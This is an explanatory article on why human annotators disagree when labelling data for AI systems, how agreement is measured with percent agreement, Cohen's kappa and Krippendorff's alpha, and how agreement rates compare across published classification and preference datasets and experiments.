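# Annotator disagreement and the aggregation of human labels in classification and generative tasks

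## What annotators are asked to do and how their agreement is measured

Annotator disagreement is variation in how people judge the same item when producing data for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Developers pay these people, called annotators or raters, to sort items into classes, score or compare the output of language models, and write examples of good output. Developers then train systems on these judgements and test finished systems against them. When several annotators judge the same item, developers usually combine their judgements into one label or score, which is called aggregation. The best way to do this depends on why the annotators disagreed, which is seldom clear from the judgements alone.

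Annotation tasks fall into two broad kinds. In a classification task, an annotator assigns an item to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by marking a comment as toxic or not toxic. In a generative task, an annotator judges or writes open-ended output, such as a chatbot's answer. People mostly use language models for open-ended work. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), contractors sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's early models. About 57% were for open-ended generation and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering. Developers often cannot write a rule for what makes open-ended output good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, presents human feedback as a response to that problem.

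In a classification task, an annotator might read the comment "Nobody asked you, go back to school" under a news article and label it toxic or not toxic. In a generative task, an annotator might compare two answers from a language model to the request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", one of the samples Ouyang and colleagues wrote to illustrate what their customers ask for. If one answer gives five brisk practical steps and the other gives five gentler suggestions with a few sentences on each, the annotator has to say which is better.

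### What a correct answer could mean

Whether "toxic" is the correct label for the comment depends on which question the annotator is answering. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) compares two such questions for hate speech. The first, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", refers to a written standard. In this approach, which the paper calls prescriptive, the dataset's creators fix one belief in their guidelines and annotators apply it. If the guidelines count insults against other users as toxic, then the comment about school is toxic, and an annotator who disagrees has either misapplied the guidelines or found a gap in them. The second question, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", refers to the annotator's own view. Under this descriptive approach, the post has no single correct label, and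 two opposite labels can both be right as long as each annotator reports their view accurately.

Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers in natural language processing have mostly not chosen between them, and that the resulting labels neither record a range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently. Someone who later uses such a dataset cannot tell whether annotators disagreed about the comment because one of them was careless, an instruction was vague or their opinions differed.

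The career answers raise the same problem, and less of the judgement can be checked. An answer with four ideas has failed, because the user asked for five. But the annotator also has to weigh brevity against warmth, and no guideline settles every such trade-off. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have, each of which gives "better" a different meaning. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide, so that the better answer is the one the designers would have picked. They may supply evidence, either about facts (does an answer contain false information?) or about what a community thinks (which answer would most users like?). Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, in which case no answer is correct until they have chosen it.

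Coyne counts the OpenAI project as a case of extension, because Ouyang and colleagues state that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator whose own views stayed the same could therefore rank two answers to a risky question differently at the two stages. Annotators also had to infer what the person making each request wanted. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain the low agreement common in work on human feedback, but testing this conjecture requires experiments that vary the instructions.

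Lambert points out that a preferred answer is only better than the alternatives offered, and all of the answers may be wrong.

### Scores, choices and free writing

In generative tasks, the simplest judgement is a score for a single output. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate the overall quality of each output from 1 to 7 and answer a series of yes/no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or made up facts. The yes/no questions are classification tasks with generated text as the item. Chat products often collect a cruder score, a thumbs up or down.

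For training, developers more commonly ask for a choice between two outputs, known as a pairwise preference. On a five-point scale of the kind Lambert describes, the annotator can choose A much better, A better, a tie, B better or B much better. An eight-point scale has no midpoint and so rules out ties. In early work, Anthropic recorded eight levels of preference but reduced them to A or B to train its reward model. Annotators can also rank several outputs at once. In the OpenAI project, they ranked four to nine outputs for each request, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

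Annotators may also write text, either composing an example answer from scratch, as they did for about 13,000 prompts in the OpenAI project, or commenting on an answer that a model produced. Two people who respond to the career question will almost never write the same text, so counting identical responses cannot measure whether they agree.

A pairwise preference is formally a class label too, with the classes A and B, or A, B and tie. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, treats its preferences this way and computes agreement over four labels. Classification and generative tasks therefore differ in what annotators judge and by what standard, as well as in format. A guideline can define "toxic" so that it keeps the same meaning from one comment to the next, but "A" names only a position on the screen, and what makes A better may be accuracy for one prompt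 and tone for another. Annotators can still agree well on pairwise judgements when a project fixes the standard. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gave three annotators a protocol with four axes of comparison, and their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### How judgements become training data and tests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a training signal. Developers start with a model that can already follow requests, often because they have trained it on answers that annotators wrote. Annotators then compare the model's outputs, and where several annotators have compared the same outputs, developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, or score.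 The answer annotators preferred tends to get the higher score, and the gap between two scores represents the odds that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers with high scores. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, made by a team of about 40 contractors. The annotators' mistakes and personal tastes can both pass through the reward model into the finished system. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert divides into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with RLHF at the centre of preference tuning.

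Researchers also use the same kinds of judgement to test models. For a toxicity classifier, the test set consists of comments labelled by annotators, and accuracy is the share of comments on which the classifier's label matches theirs. For a chatbot, annotators compare its answers with those of another system on prompts not used in training. Using this method, Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred their largest model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Both figures depend on human judgement, so disagreement between annotators limits how informative either can be.

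### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how closely, different annotators give the same judgement of the same item. The simplest measure is percent agreement, which is the number of items on which two annotators give the same label divided by the number both labelled. With more than two annotators, researchers can average it over all pairs. Percent agreement is easy to interpret, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who toss coins to decide whether comments are toxic will agree on about half of them.

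Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each labelled at random while keeping their own class frequencies. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance, Pₒ − Pₑ, by the maximum possible, 1 − Pₑ. It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators and calculates Pₑ from how often the whole group used each class.

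Suppose two annotators label 100 comments and agree on 80. If each calls half of the comments toxic, then by chance both would say "toxic" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the comments and "not toxic" on another 0.25. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose toxic comments are rare, and each annotator labels 90 of the 100 as not toxic. If they still agree on 80, Pₑ becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

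| | Both classes used equally | "Not toxic" used 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "toxic" | 40 | 0 |
| Only the first annotator says "toxic" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second annotator says "toxic" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "not toxic" | 40 | 80 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement (Pₑ) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

The value is negative despite 80% agreement because the annotators never agree that a comment is toxic. Each labels ten comments toxic and they disagree on twenty, so every comment that one labels toxic is one that the other labels non-toxic. This pair therefore gives a developer no reliable examples of toxicity, a problem that the 80% figure obscures.

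Kappa can also be low when annotators agree on nearly every item. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use a user's remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0 because someone who accepts everything will match 199 acceptances by chance alone. The check contained almost no rejections, so it gave no evidence on whether the annotators would agree about one, and the zero does not show that they were careless. For data like this, some researchers report Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) describes AC1 as more stable when one class dominates.

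Pairwise preferences seldom have this problem. If developers show the two outputs in random order, A and B should each win about half the time, and chance agreement is close to 0.50. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. On a balanced two-way choice, 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If the annotators could also declare a tie, and used all three labels equally, chance agreement would fall to 0.33 and the same 73% would give a kappa of about 0.60.

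Two sets of labels can have similar percent agreement but very different kappas when the classes in one are more uneven. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. When Röttger and colleagues asked people whether they personally felt that posts were hateful, pairs of annotators agreed slightly more often, 73.9% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.20. Those two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 0.67, as happens when one class has roughly 80% of the labels.

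### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa in its basic form needs two annotators who have both labelled every item, and it counts all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha removes these limits. It works with any number of annotators, with gaps in the data and with several types of scale. The formula in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement:

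α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random.

In Krippendorff's smallest example, two annotators, Meg and Owen, label ten items as 0 or 1. They agree on six, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.40. Between them they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Two of these labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.400 / 0.442, or about 0.095, so agreement of 60% is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa for the same items is 0.091. The two coefficients differ because alpha pools both annotators' labels and corrects for the small sample, while kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. For two annotators with complete data, the coefficients are only approximately equivalent, although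 James calls them mathematically equivalent.

For scores, the size of a disagreement matters. Two annotators who give an answer 4 and 5 out of 5 are closer than two who give it 1 and 5. Alpha takes account of this by weighting each mismatch by a squared distance. For unordered classes, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. For numbers on an evenly spaced scale, it is the squared difference between them. Quality ratings usually fall between these cases: they are ordinal, meaning that a 5 is above a 4 but nobody can say by how much. For ordinal labels, the squared distance between ranks c and k is

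δ²(c, k) = [ n(c) + … + n(k) − (n(c) + n(k)) / 2 ]²

where n(c) is the number of times annotators used rank c, and the sum runs over every rank from c to k. In one of Krippendorff's examples, annotators used ranks 1, 2 and 3 nine, thirteen and ten times. The distance between ranks 1 and 2 is 9 + 13 − (9 + 13) / 2 = 11, which gives 121 when squared. The distance between ranks 1 and 3 is 9 + 13 + 10 − (9 + 10) / 2 = 22.5, which gives about 506. A disagreement that spans a heavily used part of the scale therefore counts for more, and a rank that nobody uses adds nothing.

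Alpha depends on the choice of distance. For those same labels, from four annotators and twelve items, alpha is 0.743 if the values are unordered classes, 0.815 if they are ordinal and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers. The last two alphas are higher because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring values. Anyone comparing an alpha for class labels with one for quality scores needs to know which distance was used for each.

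Correlation cannot replace either coefficient because it ignores differences in annotators' average ratings. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of benchmarks for emotional text generation, first presented correlations of about 0.17 between its three annotators as low but positive agreement. However, their mean ratings differed widely, at 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and ordinal alpha was 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Such differences matter less to a developer who only wants to rank outputs than to one who wants an average score, which would depend on who did the rating.

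### Why cut-offs are conventions

Researchers often judge a coefficient against a threshold such as 0.8. In the best-known scale, published in 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered no evidence for these boundaries. Social scientists who use alpha commonly ask for at least 0.80 and accept values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. A coefficient of 0.71 is therefore substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions under the convention for alpha. James notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted.

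Using a single threshold also ignores differences between tasks. Suppose that two annotators, working independently, each pick the correct class 85% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other classes. Kappa is 0.49 with two equally common classes and 0.69 with ten, although the annotators are equally accurate in both cases. A more sensible minimum depends on how serious a wrong conclusion would be.

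High agreement does not prove that labels are correct. Annotators who share a bias or faithfully follow a crude guideline will agree with one another and still miss what the researchers wanted to measure. In some projects, agreement is the wrong goal. Coyne argues that agreement coefficients suit projects in which annotators aim at a common standard, whether the designers' wishes or the facts, but not those in which annotators represent the range of views in a population. A low kappa on a question about personal feelings may show that the group is divided and is poor evidence that the annotators were careless.

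### Three readings of disagreement

An agreement coefficient measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. Some may have made an error, such as misreading the comment, clicking the wrong button or misapplying the guideline, in which case more care or more annotators would recover the correct judgement. Annotators may also differ in what they value. One prefers brisk career advice, another prefers warmth, and neither is mistaken. Or an annotator may have had no settled view about the two answers and, having to choose one, formed a preference on the spot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw this last possibility from sixty years of behavioural research, which has found that people readily answer questions on which they hold no opinion. They accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear gap in quality, probably do rest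 on stable preferences, but argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the answers.

It can be hard to tell why annotators disagree in a real case. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. These annotators may not disagree about values at all, since they are answering different questions. A developer who mistakes this for a difference in values might build a separate model for each group when a clearer instruction would have been enough. The three explanations for disagreement can be tested because they lead to different expectations. Errors should become rarer with training and care. Real differences between annotators should persist and show up consistently across the items each person labels. An annotator who had no settled judgement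 may well give a different answer on seeing the item again.

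## Agreement rates across published datasets

Most published agreement figures are hard to compare because researchers use different coefficients, scales and numbers of annotators. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. As part of that work, they used a single metric, Krippendorff's alpha, to measure agreement among the human annotators of 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They took 300 items from each dataset, repeatedly drew three human judgements per item and averaged the resulting alphas, so a dataset with 100 judgements per item gains no advantage over one with three.

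### Twenty datasets on one metric

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Possible answers | Judgements per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness in a text | 5, ordered | 3 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10H | What a small photograph shows | 10, unordered | 30 | 0.88 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | Quality of an image caption | 4, ordered | 3 | 0.87 |
| CEBaB | Star rating of a restaurant review | 5, ordered | 3–4 | 0.72 |
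| ConvAbuse | Severity of abuse in a conversation with a chatbot | 5, ordered | 3–8 | 0.72 |
| SummEval | Quality of a machine-written summary | 5, ordered | 3 | 0.60 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Severity of hate speech | 3, ordered | 4–815 | 0.53 |
| FER+ | Facial expression in a photograph | 8, unordered | 10 | 0.51 |
| Scruples | Moral judgement of a real-life anecdote | 5, unordered | 30 | 0.38 |
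| 10k-Prompts | Quality of a prompt | 5, ordered | 3–5 | 0.37 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness of an argument | 7, ordered | 3 | 0.31 |
| ChaosNLI | Whether one statement follows from another | 3, unordered | 100 | 0.28 |
| MultiPref | Which of two chatbot answers is better, and by how much | 5, ordered | 4 | 0.28 |
| DICES-350 | Safety of a conversation with a chatbot | 3, ordered | 123 | 0.20 |
| EPIC | Whether a text is ironic | 2 | 5–8 | 0.20 |
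| T2I-DPO | Which of two generated images is better | 2 | 8 | 0.12 |
| Vibe-Arena | Which of two landing pages is better | 2 | 15 | 0.12 |
| SOMOS | Quality of synthetic speech | 5, ordered | 16–27 | 0.05 |
| T2V-Preference | Which of two generated videos is better | 2 | 74–90 | 0.04 |
| TTS-Preference | Which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural | 2 | 15 | 0.01 |

All five datasets of pairwise preferences have an alpha of 0.28 or less. Alpha varies much more for ratings and class labels, from 0.05 to 0.90.

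Some of the high figures come from rating scales rather than class labels. CEBaB, usually described as sentiment classification, and ConvAbuse, usually described as abuse detection, both used a five-point ordered scale, so their alpha of 0.72 counts a near miss as partial agreement. Among tasks where annotators picked from unordered classes or gave a yes/no answer, the alphas are 0.88 for objects in photographs, 0.51 for facial expressions, 0.38 for moral judgements, 0.28 for inference and 0.20 for irony. Only the first two are clearly above the preference datasets. MultiPref also used an ordered scale, while the other four preference datasets forced a two-way choice, so part of the gap between 0.28 and 0.12 may come from the format.

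For a two-way choice, a low alpha can be expressed as a split in the vote. Suppose a share p of annotators would choose output A for a given pair, and that A and B win equally often across the dataset. Two annotators then agree on that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². Correcting for chance agreement of 0.5 gives (2p − 1)², and alpha is the average of this quantity over all pairs. The alpha of 0.12 for images would result if annotators split about 67 to 33 on every pair. For videos, 0.04 corresponds to a 60 to 40 split, and for voices, 0.01 corresponds to 55 to 45. But an alpha of 0.12 would also result if annotators were unanimous on 12% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The difference matters a good deal for training a model on the results, because most pairs have no favourite in the second case, whereas every pair has a slight one in the first.

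Each photograph in CIFAR-10H has an original label from outside the annotation project, so researchers can check annotators' answers against it. Omar and colleagues found that the average annotator matched this label 94% of the time. If two people independently mislabeled 6% of the images, with errors spread evenly over the ten classes, their alpha would be about 0.87. The observed alpha is 0.88, so ordinary error is enough to explain the amount of disagreement. Researchers cannot run the same calculation on preferences between two generated images, because no label exists apart from what people prefer.

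### Classification tasks with low agreement

ChaosNLI has the same alpha as MultiPref to two decimal places (0.28), although its question sounds far more objective. Annotators read two short texts and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. However, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) deliberately chose difficult cases when they built the dataset for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* For the standard inference task, they took items on which only three of five earlier annotators had chosen the majority label. A random sample of inference items would almost certainly produce a higher alpha.

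DICES-350 has features of both classification and generative tasks. Its annotators choose from a fixed set of labels, but they are judging the safety of conversations with a chatbot. All 123 annotators labelled all 350 conversations, so Omar and colleagues could calculate agreement separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Alpha ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 within the groups, compared with 0.20 for everyone together. People who shared one of these characteristics therefore agreed with one another about as little as the whole pool did. If demographic differences explain the disagreement in this dataset, they do so through combinations of characteristics rather than any single one.

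Agreement can also be low in classification tasks whose items were not chosen for their difficulty. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated coding tasks from 14 published political science studies. For each task, they drew a simple random sample of 100 texts from the original collection. The three, all doctoral students in political science, independently decided whether each text contained a given concept.

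| Concept | Average pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Taxes | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Finance | 86.0% | 0.64 |
| Moral rhetoric | 84.7% | 0.46 |
| Climate security | 87.3% | 0.43 |
| Gun control | 72.0% | 0.41 |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.39 |
| Fund allocation | 85.3% | 0.38 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
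| Art of rulership | 75.3% | 0.36 |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 70.0% | 0.22 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

The seven tasks with the highest agreement have an average alpha of 0.61, close to the figure for SummEval. The other seven average 0.28, the same as MultiPref. In every task, the same three people answered a yes/no question about each of 100 texts, but agreement ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Economic subjects with a recognisable vocabulary, such as taxes and fiscal policy, ranked near the top, and emotive rhetoric ranked last. Moral rhetoric scored above fund allocation, however, so concrete subjects did not always rank above abstract ones.

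These coders had no training or practice round and did not discuss hard cases, because Nakamura and colleagues wanted them to have only the information given to the language models. They also worked from instructions reconstructed from the published articles. Nakamura and colleagues accept that their figures probably understate the agreement a trained team would reach. As a check, the same three people coded texts from two further studies using the original instructions. On a three-category task about political texts, their average alpha was 0.51, compared with 0.45 among the six original coders. On a task about nostalgic rhetoric, it was 0.55, compared with 0.56 among the four original coders. On these two tasks, at least, the original coders also reached only moderate agreement.

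Annotators can show only moderate agreement even when they are recording facts from a document. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), 12 academics, from master's students to professors, read research papers and noted how each described its annotators. Their average alpha was 0.585, with raw agreement of 79.2%. Alpha was above 0.8 for details that papers state outright, such as pay, and lower where the reader had to interpret, such as whether annotators counted as experts. A similar audit in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found 81% agreement on yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, in a trial set of five papers. Much of the difficulty came from vague descriptions in the papers.

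### Generated text that people score alike

SummEval and SOMOS both collected quality scores for machine output on a five-point scale, but SummEval's alpha is 0.60 and SOMOS's is 0.05. Because the formats are so similar, the gap must come from the items, the annotators or the procedure, all of which differ between the two.

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021), the same three experts scored all 1,600 summaries, then reviewed any of their scores that stood out from the other experts'. Agreement among them rose from about 0.41 after the first round to about 0.71 after the second. The high figure for summaries thus partly reflects a chance to reconsider, which few preference projects give their annotators.

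SOMOS used a large, changing pool of listeners, and its clips were hard to tell apart. All the synthetic clips imitate the same speaker, and one program converted every system's output into sound, so that any difference between clips would come from the part of the system under study (Maniati, Vioni and colleagues, 2022). This also removed many of the large quality differences on which listeners could easily have agreed.

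*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the most striking agreement on generated text. Nine people independently scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the correlation between two annotators' scores averaged 0.967, with a minimum of 0.939. Tiwari also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the average of the nine scores, which is equivalent to about 0.965 for a single annotator. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure penalises differences in how generously annotators score. The annotators therefore put the answers in nearly the same order and gave them nearly the same marks.

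Tiwari does not explain this consistency or say who the nine annotators were. They may have agreed because many of the answers were short and plainly wrong. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards and often fails at questions that recent chatbots answer easily. Half of the answers were no more than 77 characters long, and 60 of the 100 questions concerned facts, mathematics or reasoning, where an annotator can usually check the answer.

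A wider spread in answer quality also raises the correlation between annotators, even if they are no more careful. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a personal error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If quality itself has a standard deviation of 27 points, the expected correlation between two annotators is 27² / (27² + 5²), or about 0.97. If the answers came from several strong models and quality had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.50. The error size is invented, but the calculation shows how ordinary, attentive annotators could produce both Tiwari's result and the low figures for preferences.

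Alternatively, the nine may have shared a marking scheme or had similar training. Agreement this close on a 101-point scale is too rare to expect from nine strangers. Having the same people score answers from two good chatbots would help distinguish between the explanations.

### Agreement in early RLHF projects and crowdwork

The first large projects to train language models on human preferences reported percent agreement, so their results cannot be compared directly with the alphas in the table. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors compare summaries of online posts. The contractors agreed with the researchers on about 77% of comparisons (±2 percentage points), and the researchers agreed with one another on about 73% (±4 percentage points). Given these margins of error, the two rates are about the same.

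In OpenAI's next project, Ouyang and colleagues found similar rates for a much broader set of requests. Contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, whose judgements were used only for evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had screened the first group partly for agreement with its researchers but had not screened the second, so screening cannot explain why agreement exceeded 70%.

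*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower rate, with Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreeing about 63% of the time on average. The paper calls this poor compared with the summarisation project. Anthropic had mostly let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and had not selected them for agreement.

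On a balanced two-way choice, correcting for chance turns 73% agreement into 0.46, 77% into 0.54 and 63% into 0.26. Anthropic's 0.26 is close to the 0.28 for MultiPref, while OpenAI's figures are higher than those for any preference dataset that Omar and colleagues compared. OpenAI's figures may be higher partly because the outputs of earlier models varied more in quality. Answers that ignored the request were common when OpenAI's annotators compared early models, and such answers are easy to reject. The three projects also differed in their annotators, instructions and prompts, so the effect of output quality cannot be isolated from the published rates.

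In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked crowdworkers without special training whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. The crowdworkers were right about 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. The best of three short forms of training raised accuracy only to 55%. Disagreement among these annotators mostly reflected guessing, even though every text had a correct label.

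In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer compared how crowdworkers and English teachers rated stories by people and by a language model. The teachers rated the human stories higher, but the crowdworkers, who had passed strict entry requirements, did not distinguish between the two kinds. The crowdworkers did better when they saw a human story and a generated one together. Low agreement on a crowdsourcing platform may therefore reflect the annotators and the presentation as much as the text. Generated text has since become much harder to tell from human writing.

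### Why the rates are not directly comparable

The choice of items can change agreement by as much as the choice of task. Nakamura and colleagues recruited specialists for two of their 14 tasks, on climate security and fiscal policy. For each task, the specialists coded ten texts on which 13 language models had agreed most and ten on which the models had agreed least. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, although the question, instructions and specialists were the same for both. Item choice also affects agreement in preference projects that compare outputs from similar models, or two outputs from the same model, because these pairs are close by design. Developers may want such pairs, since a reward model learns little from an obvious choice, but the agreement rate then depends more on the pairs than on how far people's tastes differ.

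Agreement also depends on the annotator pool. On the easier texts, where the specialists agreed 93% of the time, pairs of crowdworkers agreed only 60% of the time. They agreed 66% of the time on the harder texts, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting them. In the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues compared, the three judgements for an item could come from a fixed panel of three, as in SummEval, or from a pool of thousands who each saw a few items, as in Measuring-Hate-Speech. In two of the three datasets with the highest alphas, Loneliness and Flickr8k-Expert, the same three people judged every item. A small panel can develop common habits, which raise agreement even if outsiders would not share them.

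Class balance can change how tasks with similar percentage agreement rank on alpha. In the political science replications, coders agreed on 90% of texts about commercial issues and 88% of texts about fiscal policy, but the alphas were 0.37 and 0.73. These figures imply that about 9% of the labels for commercial issues were positive, compared with about 34% for fiscal policy. At 9%, a sample of 100 texts contains so few positives that changing one label can move alpha considerably. James recommends reporting the uncertainty of agreement estimates for reasons like this, and the difference between 0.37 and 0.39 in the table of coding tasks should not be treated as meaningful.

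Many studies publish no agreement figure. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers on long-form text generation that used human evaluation, drawn from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Of those that reported having more than one annotator, 51% gave an agreement figure, or 46% of all the papers. Nearly a quarter did not say how many annotators they had used. Papers that reported agreement calculated it on a median of 190 samples, and the most common panel was three people. Mei and colleagues point out that leaving the figure out can be reasonable, for example when annotators settle their differences by discussion and deliver a joint label.

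Reporting gaps are larger for generative tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Studies that used annotators to evaluate model output were less likely to describe quality controls, including agreement, than studies that used them to build datasets. Since judging model output is a generative task, agreement is reported least often where the table of alphas shows it is lowest. Researchers who obtain a poor figure also have a reason to omit it, so typical agreement on generated text may be lower than the published rates suggest. Neither audit could measure agreement in the papers that did not report it.

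## Experiments that change the question, the instructions or the annotators

Because published datasets differ in many ways at once, researchers can learn more about the causes of disagreement by keeping the items fixed and changing one thing, such as the question format, the instructions or the annotators.

### Scoring and comparing the same answers

Many developers collect pairwise preferences because they believe people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to score one answer alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same people do both. They took 720 prompts from the data Anthropic had collected for its early assistant, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. Each prompt came with its preceding conversation and two candidate responses. The annotators were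 33 students on a graduate computer science course, who had an hour of interactive training.

In one condition, the students scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better one was a little better or much better, which gives a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Each student did both tasks on the same 40 prompts, at different times and in a different order, and two students judged each prompt. The instructions left "quality" undefined so that students could interpret it themselves.

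| Agreement between the two students | Single scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the five-point labels | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Labels three or four points apart | 9.8% | 13% |
| Same preference (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one chose neither | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa on the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. If comparing were easier than scoring, the students should have agreed more when they compared, but kappa on the five-point labels was slightly lower for comparisons. For a fairer test of the same kind of judgement in both formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev could derive a preference from each pair of scores, since a student who gave A a 4 and B a 2 had in effect preferred A. Derived preferences should be less reliable than direct ones because they combine the errors in two scores, but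 kappa was 0.38 for derived preferences and 0.40 for direct choices. These small differences do not show that scoring is better, but they do not support the usual reason for preferring comparisons.

The students also tended to disagree on different items in the two formats. The correlation between the size of the disagreement on an item in one format and in the other was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' labels were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Two unrelated sets of about these sizes would overlap by roughly 0.11. Individual students' scores implied the same preference as their own direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students made the same direct choice.

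Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the item. Two annotators per item are too few to establish this, because each item then yields a single difference, which is a very rough measure of how contested the item is. Suppose the format has no effect, and two judgements differ widely 50% of the time on half of the items and 10% of the time on the other half. If disagreements occurred independently in each format at those rates, the correlation between formats would be only about 0.19.

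The same two students judged a given item both times, so stable differences of opinion should have raised the correlation. Either the format changed what they disagreed about or their judgements shifted between sittings. Nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Two judgements are also too few to distinguish an item that divides people evenly from one on which a single student had an unusual view.

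Combining the formats did not resolve the disagreement on difficult items. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled all four labels for each item, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, up from 0.44 with the comparisons alone.

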